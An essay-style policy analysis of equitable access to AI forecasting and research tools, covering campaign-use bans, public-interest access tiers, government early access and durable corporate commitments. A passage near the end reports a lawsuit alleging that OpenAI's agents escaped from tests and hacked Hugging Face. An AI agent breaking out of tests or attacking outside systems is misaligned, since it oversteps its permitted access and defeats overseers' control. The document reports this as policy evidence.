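A strict ban can hurt small challengers more than established politicians. A national party that loses access to an AI research assistant can hire researchers, pay a consultancy or run an open-weight model on its own servers. A first-time candidate with two volunteers may be unable to do any of these. A banned campaign loses only the tool's advantage over the best substitute it can find, so the party may lose almost nothing while the volunteer campaign loses most of the tool's benefit.

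Even an equal loss matters more to a small campaign. If getting around the ban costs $3,000, as in the earlier invented example, that is 0.03% of a $10 million budget but 6% of a $50,000 one. The small campaign may also be more afraid of breaking the rule, because it has no lawyer to explain what "implied" advocacy means.

The Dean Phillips case partly supports the objection. The best-known enforcement of OpenAI's ban was against supporters of a challenger to a sitting president. But the committee behind the bot had received $1 million from the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman, so it was not poorly funded.

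The strength of the objection depends on what the provider bans. Losing help with research hurts a small campaign badly, because it will usually know less without that help. Losing help with mass messages may hurt it less, because even with that help it would have to pay for advertising space, phone lists and postage. Unrestricted mass messaging could therefore widen the gap between rich campaigns, which can afford to send 100 versions of a message, and poor ones, which may struggle to send one, although nobody seems to have measured this.

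A ban on campaigns as actors conflicts more directly with the argument in Forethought's 2024 essay that opposition parties may need powerful epistemic tools about as soon as governments do. A governing party can draw on civil servants who use AI to analyse policy, and the ban doesn't cover them because ministries aren't campaigns. The opposition may have only its party organisation, which the ban does cover. It would then struggle to check the government's forecasts of what a tax cut will cost, even though both sides will argue about those forecasts in front of voters.

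Governments can also negotiate with providers. Anthropic may sign contracts that adapt its restrictions to the public mission of some government customers, and OpenAI can grant exceptions case by case and gives national security as its main example. These arrangements don't let a governing party campaign with the tools, but an opposition party has much less to offer a provider in return for special terms.

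Rules against deception are easier to reconcile with Forethought's argument, but they carry a risk that the same essay raises about laws. A law against blatant falsehoods by AI systems could help if people judged the falsehoods reasonably, but could do great harm if it were used to push a political agenda. A provider that bans "misleading" political content takes on a similar power. If it wrongly judges a challenger's claim about a minister to be misleading, it protects the minister from fair criticism. The rule is safer when it covers facts the provider can check, such as the date of an election or who sponsored a message.

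### What a ban can still achieve

Defenders of a ban can answer that even a rule that is easy to evade deters casual users. Someone who wants to flood a local forum with posts about a school board election may give up after one refusal, even though an open-weight model would write the posts. Campaigns that care about their reputation may comply without any enforcement, because a newspaper could report the violation. But the ban also burdens these users most, and if it deters only people who respect rules, it needs to be narrow or it will mainly stop harmless work.

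No provider has published an estimate of how many people its rule deters. A provider could get a rough estimate by taking the users whose requests look like mass campaign messages and showing a random half of them a short notice about the rule. It could then compare how many in each half continue. The comparison would miss those who left for another provider, so a survey of campaign consultants would also help.

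The second defence of a written rule is that it gives the provider grounds to remove someone. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models (2024)* contrasts usage policies with developers' model cards, which list uses a model isn't meant for but don't legally bind anyone. A provider that closes a party's account without a clear rule will look partisan, and may hesitate for that reason. OpenAI could point to two published prohibitions when it suspended Delphi. This defence requires the provider to apply the rule to every party alike, which voters will find easier to believe if the provider publishes its decisions.

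For an epistemic AI tool, a narrow rule of this kind would keep most of the benefits of a ban without taking research away from anyone:

> Nobody may use this tool to make or send political messages that conceal who is behind them, impersonate a real person, or give false information about voting. Nobody may use it to decide which individual voters receive a message. Parties, campaigns and advocacy groups may use it for research, forecasts and fact-checking on the same terms as everyone else.

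The candidate, the union and the think tank could all go ahead, provided the union named itself in the guide. The party could write openly to pensioners, students and parents, but it couldn't use the tool to pick out individual voters from a database. When each voter gets a private message, journalists and opponents may never see it, so a party can promise lower rents to tenants and higher ones to landlords without anyone noticing. This is a reason for the limit even if tailored messages aren't unusually persuasive. A related law, suggested in the Forethought essay, would bar AI systems from systematically making contradictory statements to different audiences.

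The rule wouldn't stop the trade association's leaflet or prevent the incumbent's campaign from sending its accurate forecast to her rival's supporters. To prevent the second, a provider could also ban using the tool to discourage people from voting, as OpenAI has done. It should then make clear that publishing a forecast of a one-sided race doesn't violate the ban, or news sites may stop reporting such forecasts.

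Before relying on the rule, the provider can repeat the Mozilla Foundation's exercise on a larger scale. It could give a tester $500 and a week to produce 1,000 messages from fake local residents, once through the app and once through the developer interface. The tester would record the refusals, the hours spent and when anyone at the company noticed. A second tester could send the tool 100 honest research requests on behalf of a small campaign and count the refusals.

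## Setting up access tiers for public-interest users

If newspapers, political parties and hedge funds may all use a tool for research on the same terms, the hedge funds still benefit most, because they can spend more on each question and hire people to act on the answers. An access tier for public-interest users is meant to narrow that gap.

### Price, computing, capabilities and timing

A tier can give its members four different things. A programme that offers one of them often leaves out the others.

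| What the tier gives | Invented example | Who may still lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Lower price | A charity pays $2 for an $8 forecast | A charity whose question needs $800 of computing |
| Larger computing budget | A watchdog's tool can read 500 pages per question, not 20 | A watchdog with nobody to check the results |
| Stronger capabilities | A newsroom can search officials' financial disclosures, which the public version blocks | A newsroom that can't prove it is one |
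| Earlier start | Election officials get the tool a month before the public | Everyone who has to wait |

Discounts alone may not give public-interest users forecasts as accurate as those of richer users if accuracy keeps rising with the computing used on a question. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of computing raises a forecaster's score by one point. A hedge fund that spends $800 on a question buys 100 times as much computing as a charity that spends $8. That is about 6.6 doublings, so the fund scores 6.6 points higher. A 75% discount lets the charity buy four times as much computing for its $8, which narrows the gap by two points to 4.6. The fund can restore the old gap by raising its spending to $3,200. In general, a discount of *d* adds log₂(1/(1 − *d*)) doublings, so even a 90% discount adds only 3.3.

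Accuracy may not rise this steadily. In the tests described earlier, models that read more pages tended to gain more from searching, but research agents that made more searches cited their sources much less reliably. A provider can test this by running the same 200 resolved questions at $8, $80 and $800 per question and scoring the answers. A discount is enough if the scores level off at $8, but the tier needs to include a computing budget if they are still rising at $800.

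### Cheaper satellite images and who used them

Scientists also gained cheaper access to the Landsat images that helped small mining companies find gold. From 1985 a private operator ran the programme, charged $4,400 per image and prohibited buyers from sharing. When the US government took the programme back in 1995, the price fell to $2,500 and scientists could share images with one another for free. Nagaraj, Shears and de Vaan (2020), in *Improving data access democratizes and diversifies science*, studied the effect using about 24,000 publications. A typical study needed at least six images, and six cost $26,400 before the change and $15,000 after it, or less if a colleague already had some of them.

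Nagaraj and colleagues compared places that already had many clear images by 1985 with places that had few, often because of cloud or technical faults. Scientific interest in the environment was growing anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown little about the effect of cheaper access. That effect should be larger where there were more images to buy. Relative to the poorly covered places, the number of papers about the well-covered ones roughly tripled after 1995, and the number of highly cited papers rose about sixfold.

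Most of the growth came from scientists with fewer resources. Universities ranked 50th to 200th in the world gained more than the top 50, and countries outside the high-income group gained more than rich ones. The result for countries is stronger evidence, since a university ranked 150th in the world is hardly poor. Newcomers also studied different things. Papers by first-time users covered 3,982 places that nobody had studied with Landsat before, compared with 1,965 for papers by experienced users. After adjusting for the newcomers' larger number of papers, the difference was about 15%. One example is research on a freshwater snail that spreads disease in Sichuan, a subject that Western scientists might have ignored.

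The figures on new places are descriptive and don't prove that cheaper access caused the change. A bigger problem for anyone planning a tier is that the lower price and the permission to share took effect together, and Nagaraj and colleagues think sharing may have mattered more. The new terms applied to every scientist, whereas an access tier is for selected users, who usually aren't allowed to share.

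### Cheaper journals and who joined

Research4Life is a closer precedent, since it gives selected institutions access to academic journals that others pay for. The World Health Organization and six publishers founded it in 2001, and it now has over 10,000 registered institutions, according to STM's *Research4Life / Outreach*. Institutions in the poorest countries (Group A) pay nothing, while those in somewhat richer countries (Group B) pay $1,500 a year for the programme run by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency.

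Mueller-Langer, Scheufen and Waelbroeck, in *Does online access promote research in developing countries?*, evaluated the environmental science programme in Kenya, Nigeria, Bolivia, Ecuador and Peru between 2000 and 2012. They compared environmental research with other subjects at the same institution, before and after it joined, and with institutions that hadn't joined, because better universities might be more likely to join. Membership raised output in environmental science by 29.6%, with a 95% confidence interval of 18.5% to 40.6%. But the average institution published only seven articles in twelve and a half years, so the gain was about two articles. The least productive institutions barely benefited.

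By June 2012, only about 5% of eligible institutions in Group A countries and 4% in Group B countries were members. Group A paid nothing and Group B paid $1,000 a year at the time, so price was probably not the main obstacle, although the two groups differ in other ways. The 5% take-up matches the pessimistic case in the earlier example of 500 civic groups.

Membership doesn't guarantee use either. *Open(ing) Access* cites a survey of 1,150 clinicians and researchers whose institutions all had Hinari, the health programme. Only 35.1% had received formal training in it, and half had run into problems. Slow internet connections and power cuts also get in the way. Because Hinari works through an institution's password, a doctor can't join alone. *Barriers and incentives for conducting research amongst the ophthalmologists in Sub-Sahara Africa* reports that 48% of survey respondents had no access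 to it.

*Access to science and innovation in the developing world* (Cuntz, Mueller-Langer and colleagues, 2024) is a larger evaluation of Hinari, covering 99 countries. It found that members published about 0.75 more health papers per quarter than they otherwise would have (with credit for each paper split among its institutions) and took part in more clinical trials. It found no sign that inventors cited members' research more often in patents. The least productive members gained 0.40 papers per quarter and the most productive gained 0.62. For clinical trials, the gains were 0.06 and 0.32. The programme therefore widened the absolute gap between its most and least productive members, though a small institution could still have gained more in proportion to its size.

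Cheaper access seems to help many people who had been priced out, especially those who already have the skills and staff to use it. An access tier for an epistemic AI tool should therefore include training. The provider could also measure take-up from the first month and call organisations that signed up but never came back.

### What AI companies offer in late 2026

Most current programmes are discounts. *AI Discounts for Canadian Nonprofits & Charities* (Goldberg, 2026) reports that OpenAI offered registered charities up to 75% off its ChatGPT Business and Enterprise plans as of June 2026. Anthropic offers nonprofits a discount of the same size. Its *Getting Started with Claude for Nonprofits* listed a price of $8 per person per month in January 2026, with a minimum of five seats. The discounted plan did not include Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time.

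Anthropic's *Claude Team plan for scientists* (2026), in force since August 27, costs even less, with a standard seat free for 12 months. Leaders of research groups at accredited universities and nonprofit institutes can apply for up to 25 seats each if they work in the natural sciences, mathematics, computer science, engineering or related fields. The offer is limited to the first 10,000 scientists. Usage beyond the seat's allowance costs the normal rate, and the plan does not discount the developer interface, which a group would need to run thousands of forecasts automatically. Scientists with larger projects can apply for a separate grant, which Anthropic awards on merit.

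A political scientist who studies election forecasts may not qualify for Anthropic's plan for scientists, depending on how Anthropic reads "related fields". The nonprofit discount wouldn't help her either, because it excludes universities. If a similar plan were open to election monitors, its inactivity rule could cause them trouble. Anthropic may deactivate a scientist's account after 90 days without use, but an election monitor might reasonably go a year without using the tool and then need it every day for six weeks.

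In November 2026 Anthropic released one underlying model in two capability tiers, Fable and Mythos, according to its announcement *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Fable is available to everyone and has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. In October the company had merged its older security programmes into three access tiers, Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

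Neither tier was designed for the people who usually explain events to the public. A newspaper investigating a spyware company might trigger Fable's safeguards, and would then have to persuade Anthropic that it counts as a cybersecurity organisation. If a provider of epistemic tools restricts a function, such as profiling named officials, it should write the application form for access with newsrooms in mind.

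### More findings than anyone can check

Project Glasswing, Anthropic's vulnerability programme, is a good test of what happens after the right people get a powerful tool. It began in April 2026 and gave selected companies and open-source projects access to Mythos to find flaws in important software. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) describes a review of the results by Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck.

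By November 2, the programme had produced 37,966 findings, and Anthropic had listed 7,349 of them in a public ledger. After removing duplicates and withdrawn reports, Garrity counted 5,276. Anthropic had marked 217 of these, about 4%, as fixed and had reported another 4,866 to the software's maintainers. Since September, Anthropic had added 4,613 entries and recorded 15 more fixes.

The real number of fixes is probably higher than 217, perhaps much higher. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) argues that part of the criticism misreads Anthropic's data, and points out that the ledger covers only open-source software. When a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly fixes a flaw it finds in its own product, outsiders don't see the fix.

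Still, the shortage of people is real, as Anthropic acknowledges. The company wrote in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had managed to review only about 6,000 by hand. It now lets maintainers ask for a scan and sort through the results themselves, which moves some of the work to volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 he had analysed by November 6, 19 weren't vulnerabilities.

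More AI doesn't necessarily solve this. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet tested the versions of ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 that OpenAI and Anthropic reserve for verified security users. When asked to repair six serious flaws, the models rarely produced a complete repair that left the rest of the program working as before.

A watchdog group could end up in the same position. Suppose an automated analysis of public records flags 400 suspicious votes by legislators each month. If a reporter needs two days to check each vote, three reporters can check about 30. The group can't responsibly publish the other 370, because many will have innocent explanations. A fourth reporter would help this group more than a larger computing budget. A tool that ranked the 400 votes by strength of evidence would also help.

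### Who should qualify

Forethought expects the public to benefit from these tools mainly through other organisations. If so, membership of an access tier should depend on what an organisation passes on to the public. Current programmes mostly select members by legal status, which is easy to check but favours a rather different group.

A commercial local newspaper gets no nonprofit discount because it isn't a charity, although its whole product is public information. A freelance reporter doesn't qualify either, because the discount requires at least five seats. But the trade association that opposes the new ventilation standard could set up a charitable foundation for "healthy classrooms" and then qualify within minutes.

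Research4Life's rules exclude membership associations, so they would keep out the trade association, but also a nurses' union or a tenants' association. They also exclude individuals and companies, so the newspaper and the freelancer would fail again. Anthropic's nonprofit programme excludes every political organisation, which avoids subsidising campaigns but also makes a small opposition party pay full price for research.

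A better test would be based on an applicant's work and funding. The provider could ask for a year of published reporting or research that ordinary people can read, the names of everyone who supplies more than a tenth of the applicant's income, and a statement of whether the applicant or its funders trade or lobby on the subjects it covers. The newspaper, the freelancer and the tenants' newsletter could all pass. The foundation would have to name the trade association as its funder, and the provider could then refuse the foundation access or publish the connection.

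The test would miss organisations that help people without publishing much, such as public libraries or an advice centre that tells tenants whether to fight an eviction. The model licence from Research4Life (2025) lets institutions admit walk-in users, who can read the journals on the premises without being members. A provider could likewise give libraries a few terminals for walk-in users, with a librarian to help, and reach people no newspaper serves.

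Forethought adds that an organisation rarely adopts a new tool unless someone inside it is willing to risk reputation and resources on it. In a newsroom, this may be one data reporter whose editor is sceptical. A tier that requires five seats or a chief executive's signature excludes that reporter. It would be better to let one person start and have the organisation join later.

### Verifying applicants without shutting out small ones

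Anthropic uses a company called Goodstack to check nonprofit applicants, and says the check should take no more than two or three minutes. Accepted nonprofits don't have to reapply each year. This is convenient for honest charities, and it is probably strict enough for a discounted seat, since few people would set up a sham charity to save $1,500 a year.

Providers should check applicants more strictly when a tier offers more. If membership comes with $50,000 of computing, or a function that other customers can't have, a lobbying firm could easily justify spending the $2,000 or so that a convincing front group might cost. A small monthly allowance might require only a registration number or a few published articles. For a large budget, the provider could interview the applicant, confirm its funders and repeat the check every year.

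A publication record is less reliable evidence than it used to be, because AI can write a year of plausible local news in an afternoon. A reviewer could phone a few of the people quoted in an article, or look for the corrections and complaints that a real newspaper accumulates. New outlets have no record, so they could start with a small allowance and earn a larger one after six months. A front group would then have to do real reporting for that long to get the larger allowance.

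Even careful vetting of an organisation can fail to prevent misuse by the people it gives access to. Anthropic lets nonprofits add people with any email address, because many rely on volunteers and contractors. A consultant who advises both a charity and an industry lobby could use the charity's access for the lobby's work. Requiring each organisation to list its users and who else they work for would make this riskier for the consultant, though some would lie.

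### Limits on resale and onward use

With a 75% discount, a member can buy $100 of computing for $25 and sell it for $50, doubling its money and saving the buyer half. Without a limit, some members would become resellers, and the subsidy would go to their customers.

A provider can cap discounted usage, as Anthropic does when it charges scientists the normal rate for anything beyond a seat's allowance. Its terms also forbid transferring the offer. Such a cap leaves members little to resell, but it can also leave them too little computing to reach parity. One way to avoid this is to give large budgets to specific projects. A newsroom might receive $20,000 of computing for an investigation of water contracts, and questions about oil prices from its account would look odd to the provider.

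Members can also resell or share the answers. A reporter could get an excellent forecast through the tier and text the probability to a friend at a hedge fund, giving the friend a private signal at the public's expense. The provider can forbid this by contract but could hardly detect it. A stronger measure is to publish forecasts on tradable questions as soon as a member receives them, but the reporter would then lose her exclusive and might prefer not to ask. Delaying publication by even a day would protect her story but leave the friend enough time to trade.

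The contract should forbid members to sell or lend their access, but allow them to publish any finding, with its sources, for anyone to reuse. Copying an existing licence wholesale would be a mistake. Research4Life's terms, for example, protect publishers' sales by forbidding staff to give articles to anyone outside the institution, make them public or turn them into derivative works. The same terms on an AI tool would stop a newspaper from publishing what it found, and publishing is the reason for giving it access. Landsat's history suggests that permission to share can be a large part of the benefit.

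### Paying for the tier

Publishers can let one more university read a journal at almost no cost. They lose money only if that university would otherwise have subscribed, and the Research4Life licence guards against this by requiring members to keep the subscriptions they had when they registered. An AI provider, however, pays for computing each time a member asks a question. If 500 organisations each ask 20 questions a month, and each question uses $8 of computing, the bill is $960,000 a year. If each question needs $80 of computing to match what a hedge fund gets, the bill is $9.6 million.

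With that $960,000, the provider could give 500 groups 20 shallow answers a month each, or give 50 groups 20 deep ones. If deeper research adds little accuracy, the first choice is better. If it finds things that shallow research misses, 50 well-chosen newsrooms could do more for the public than 500 groups with shallow answers. The provider will be tempted to admit as many groups as possible regardless, because a large number looks good in an announcement.

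Members who can afford it could pay something. Research4Life has traditionally used the fees from Group B institutions to pay for training and outreach, according to STM. A national broadcaster could likewise pay half price, and its fee could fund training for local newspapers in how to use the tool. But even small fees can put people off. *Worldwide inequality in access to full text scientific articles*, a study of access to ophthalmology journals, found that only one of the four institutions in Group B countries had applied for Hinari.

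When the provider pays for access, members depend on a company they may need to investigate. A newspaper that gets $20,000 of free computing each year has a reason to go easy on the company that supplies it. Forethought's *AI for AI for Epistemics* warns that the builder's incentives can affect decisions about access and pricing, and that an early but mediocre tool can win trust and then be hard to displace. Giving every newsroom in a country free access to such a tool would quickly entrench it. A foundation could avoid some of these problems by giving members credits they can spend with any provider. Members could then switch when a better tool appeared, and they wouldn't all repeat the mistakes of one model.

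### Publishing the members and auditing their use

Giving providers discretion over who gets access leaves room for favouritism. Anthropic decides who is eligible for its scientists' plan "in its sole discretion", and the Research4Life licence gives publishers the same power in nearly the same words. Publishers can also withdraw access at any time. Villafuerte-Gálvez, Curioso and Gayoso (2007) reported in *Biomedical Journals and Global Poverty* that researchers in Peru could no longer rely on Hinari for leading journals. They checked the 150 available journals with the highest impact, excluding those that were free anyway, and couldn't open any of the top five from major publishers such as Nature and Elsevier.

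A company needs some discretion over whom it admits, because no written rule catches every front group. Outsiders can judge how it uses that discretion more easily if it publishes each member's name, what the member receives and when it joined, along with the number of refusals and the reasons for them. If the list included every newspaper that praised the company and none that criticised it, readers would have reason to suspect favouritism. Research4Life publishes a list of its academic members, mainly so that staff can find out whether their university has joined. Being listed could endanger some members, such as a group of exiled journalists, so an outside reviewer could confirm their eligibility privately.

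Auditing is harder when the members are journalists, because their questions can reveal an investigation. The provider can start with measurements that don't require reading the questions, such as the number of users, the amount of computing used and the time of day. If a village newspaper runs 3,000 forecasts in the week before company earnings reports, the provider should call and ask why. If the explanation is unconvincing, an independent auditor bound by confidentiality could read a sample of the questions and tell the provider only whether the member broke the rules.

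Research4Life leaves most of the work of policing abuse to its member institutions. Each one appoints a contact who has to report abuse and help stop it. This leaves little for the publishers to do, and an honest librarian will notice things that no outsider would. But if the institution is a front group, the contact works for the people committing the abuse.

Auditors should also check whether the tier helps anyone. When more qualified organisations apply than the budget can support, the provider could choose among them by lottery. This would leave less room for favouritism, and the applicants not selected would form a fair comparison group. After a year, a researcher could count how many investigations each group had published and how many factual errors each had corrected. The studies of Research4Life had to rely on elaborate statistical comparisons because institutions chose whether and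 when to join.

### Should governments get a tool first?

Early access is the most valuable benefit a tier can give members who compete with one another, as governments and oppositions do. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the federal government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result is in practice a licensing system, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

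There is a strong case for letting a government test a model early. If the model can help people break into power stations, the authorities need to know before its release. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden gives another reason to involve governments early. He thinks governments and AI companies will make some of the most important decisions about advanced AI, and he wants them to see what good AI advice can do while they still have time to prepare.

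But the essay's case for giving companies, governments and opposition parties powerful tools at about the same time is an argument against giving officials early access. Officials who receive a model for safety tests can also use it to forecast an election or work out which opposition members might change sides. Thirty days of exclusive use can be enough to capture most of a forecast's value, and a government could extend that head start if it can delay the public release while keeping its own access. Britain's experience with early access to official statistics is a reason not to rely on officials' discretion alone.

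The company that builds the tool has the longest head start because it can use a model internally for months before anyone else sees it. No access tier changes that. Parity in Finnveden's sense would require the company either to give outsiders access during that period or to limit its own use of the model for political and commercial forecasting.

A provider could let a government's testing agency examine the tool before wider release, since opening it to everyone at once would lose the benefit of testing. For up to 30 days, the agency could run an agreed set of safety tests and keep a log that an outside auditor can read. No ministry could use the tool for policy, negotiations or politics until the opposition had it too. This limit would be hard to enforce if the agency held a copy of the model, so the provider should run the tests on its own computers where it can.

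Somebody then has to decide which parties count as the opposition. Giving access to every registered party would include parties that exist only on paper, while limiting it to parties with seats would favour those already in parliament. One option is to give the tool to a legislature's research service, which answers questions from members of all parties, and let newer parties apply under the ordinary public-interest test. Finnveden also suggests having institutions with different political affiliations check AI systems, so that more people have someone they trust to vouch for the results. If the government forecasts that a tax cut will cost $4 billion, and the opposition's researchers get $9 billion from the same question on the same model, voters at least know that the answer depends on the assumptions.

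Giving a finance ministry and the opposition access to the tool on the same day won't make them equal. The ministry may have 300 economists to question the tool's output, while the opposition has three. The evaluations of Research4Life suggest that the ministry would gain more from the same access. A larger computing budget would help the opposition only until its three economists ran out of time to read the answers, so the legislature might do better to pay for a fourth economist.

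## Making the commitments survive new owners, new funding and released weights

A newsroom that plans its investigations around discounted computing depends on the provider keeping the discount. The provider can cancel a safeguard that restricted users would have to find a way around. It might do so because a new owner wants more income, an investor makes the change a condition of the next funding round, or a hedge fund offers a large sum for an exclusive feed.

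### Commitments ranked by how hard they are to undo

| Commitment | How the developer can undo it | Who can enforce it |
|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | Edit a web page | Usually nobody, unless the old text deceived customers |
| Customer contract | Let it expire, or pay for breaking it | The customer |
| Funder's condition | Repay the grant, or wait until it ends | The funder |
| Charter or public benefit status | Win the necessary votes | Shareholders, or a state attorney general if the developer is a charity |
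| Irrevocable publication | Impossible for anything already released | Nobody needs to |

The ranking is rough, since a ten-year contract with heavy penalties can be harder to escape than a charter that one founder has the votes to amend. But policy pages clearly belong at the bottom. Anthropic went from banning campaign work to allowing honest campaign work in about two years. It had good reasons, but a company with bad reasons could have made the same change.

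Suppose a forecasting company promises to release every forecast to everyone at once, and a hedge fund offers it $3 million for a one-day head start. If the promise appears only on a web page, breaking it might cost the company $200,000 in lost subscriptions. If the company also has contracts with 40 newspapers that each set a $50,000 penalty for breaking the promise, that adds $2 million. A $1 million grant that the company would have to repay brings the total to $3.2 million, which is more than the hedge fund is offering. Several moderate commitments to different parties can therefore work as well as one strong one, at least until the contracts start to expire.

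A company can't withdraw 5,000 forecasts that it has published under a permanent open licence, but it can stop publishing new ones at any time. To guard against this, it could deposit its code and question list with a university library, which would publish them if the company missed its releases for 30 days. Businesses already use similar escrow arrangements in case a software supplier goes bankrupt.

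### What the legal forms require

A nonprofit has no shareholders, and its directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. The state attorney general enforces this duty on the public's behalf. People who only use the nonprofit's tool usually can't sue to enforce it.

A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose charter names a benefit to the public. In Delaware, its directors must balance that benefit against shareholders' profits and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. They must also report to shareholders on the benefit at least every two years. Only shareholders can sue over how directors balance these interests, so a reader who loses access to free forecasts has no claim. The shareholders who sue must generally hold at least 2% of the shares between them. Shareholders can normally vote to drop the status by a simple majority.

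When Elon Musk's company xAI incorporated in Nevada as a benefit corporation, The Decoder reported that state law required it to have an outsider assess its public impact every year and to publish a report. According to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, the company gave up that status in May 2024. The change went almost unnoticed, and a year later Musk's lawyer was still calling xAI a public benefit corporation in court filings. A charter could prevent a quiet change like this by requiring 60 days' public notice before any vote to give up the status.

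In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), the legal scholar Lévesque compares Alphabet's ordinary corporation, OpenAI's changing mixture of nonprofit and company, and Anthropic's public benefit corporation with a separate trust. Lévesque concludes that all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interests, partly because building frontier AI takes so much capital. A company that builds a forecaster on somebody else's model needs far less money and so may have more freedom, though small organisations face the same pressure. Luthien, a small AI nonprofit, became a public benefit corporation partly because grants came too slowly and partly because its start-up accelerator required a for-profit structure.

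### Elicit's move out of a nonprofit

Elicit, a research assistant that finds papers and extracts information from them, is the closest precedent for an epistemic AI tool. The nonprofit research organisation Ought developed it and spun it off as a public benefit corporation in 2023. Ought sold Elicit its intellectual property, and most of Ought's staff moved to the new company (Ought, 2023). A board with no financial interest in Elicit made the decision, with advice from nonprofit lawyers and an independent valuation. Elicit took on Ought's mission of helping people reach good answers to difficult questions.

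Elicit's funding and ownership changed at the same time. It announced $9 million in seed funding and said that more than 200,000 researchers used the tool each month, at universities such as Harvard and companies such as Genentech and Novartis. Ought, the organisation best placed to notice a departure from the mission, kept shares in Elicit but expected to do very little for several years. It said it might resume its work if Elicit returned profits to investors, so its revival depended on Elicit making money.

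None of this is evidence that Elicit abandoned a safeguard. But its mission is too broad to settle most disputes about access. Elicit could claim to be helping people find good answers whether it gave universities and drug companies the same features or reserved the best ones for drug companies.

The sale also shows that a buyer can avoid a charter by taking only the code and hiring the staff, because the charter binds the company and not its software. A nonprofit selling a tool can add conditions to the sale contract, such as the return of the intellectual property if the buyer ends public access. Such a condition would lower the price, and someone would have to stay at the nonprofit to enforce it.

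### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm. Its original restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *Delaware secures structural reform and action on safety from global AI leader* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI dropped that plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

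That October, OpenAI signed a memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025). The for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation, but the nonprofit alone appoints its directors, through a special class of shares. The company needs the nonprofit's written consent to change its mission or sell itself, and the nonprofit must give the attorney general 21 days' notice before agreeing to either. On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit's board can halt a model's release. Neither side can end the memorandum alone, and a San Francisco court settles disputes.

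These terms are much stronger than a policy page. Bracy points out that the nonprofit would control the board even if it sold its whole 26% stake (*We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, 2026). Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, called the result a "substantial improvement" on the original plan (*Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring*, 2025).

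It is unclear whether the nonprofit will use its powers. A year later, nine of its 11 directors also sat on the company's board, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, so they would in effect be asking themselves for permission. The critic Robert Weissman called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

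Outsiders have found it hard to enforce OpenAI's original promises. Musk, an early donor, sued over the move away from the nonprofit structure. In May 2026 a jury found that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing, so it never decided whether OpenAI had broken its promises (Fortune, 2026).

An attorney general has more power than a donor but still needs information from the company. In November 2026, California sued OpenAI under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws over incidents in which OpenAI's agents escaped from tests, including one where they hacked the AI company Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas with little more than public material. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. A dated public log of forecasts and access decisions would help because investigators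 wouldn't have to rely on what the company chose to hand over.

For epistemic AI tools, the main weakness of OpenAI's arrangement is its scope. The memorandum protects a broad mission and decisions about safety and security. It doesn't mention political campaigning or who sees a forecast first, and it doesn't require the nonprofit's consent for changes to the usage policy. OpenAI's ban on mass campaign messages could therefore disappear overnight without breaching any of these terms. A company that wants a particular safeguard to last should put it in the charter itself:

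> The company shall release each forecast to all users at the same time, except where its published rules allow a delay to prevent serious harm. The directors may change this article only after 60 days' public notice and with the written consent of an outside trustee who has no financial interest in the company.

The trustee could be a university library or a press association. Investors will probably pay less for shares in a company with such a clause, and the clause could become a nuisance if circumstances change. It suits one or two central promises rather than a whole usage policy.

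### Releasing the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no later owner can reserve the model for a few hedge funds. But the developer can no longer refuse requests, notice 5,000 similar messages or close an account. It also can't withdraw the weights if releasing them was a mistake. According to The Decoder, the UK's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

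Neither effect is complete. If Preseen's advantage comes mostly from flight and satellite data, it could publish its model and keep most of its lead. Hardware also limits who benefits. The weights of Kimi K3, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot, take up 1.5 terabytes, so most newsrooms would have to rent access from a hosting company, which could see their requests and set its own rules. An intelligence agency with its own computers could use the model unsupervised.

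Whether to release a tool's weights depends on how the tool is likely to do harm. A tool that forecasts company earnings does harm mainly when only a few traders have it, so releasing its weights removes most of the problem. A tool that analyzes public records is more dangerous when people can use it unsupervised, because someone could profile a former partner or a local reporter. Its developer would do better to keep the model on its own servers and commit to fair access through contracts and its charter. If an equally good open-weight model already exists, releasing another adds little harm and little benefit.

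A developer can also publish each version's weights after a delay. If it releases a forecaster's weights a year after launch, it can supervise the newest version while ensuring that no buyer can permanently withhold the technology. It could deposit these weights with a library alongside its code, so that a new owner couldn't cancel the release.

### Licences that restrict use

Some developers publish weights with a licence that forbids certain uses. Responsible AI Licenses (RAIL) let anyone use and modify a model except for listed purposes, and require anyone who passes the model on to impose the same restrictions. BigScience, an international research collaboration, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022. Meta makes its acceptable use policy part of the Llama licence, so a user who breaks the policy can lose the right to use the model.

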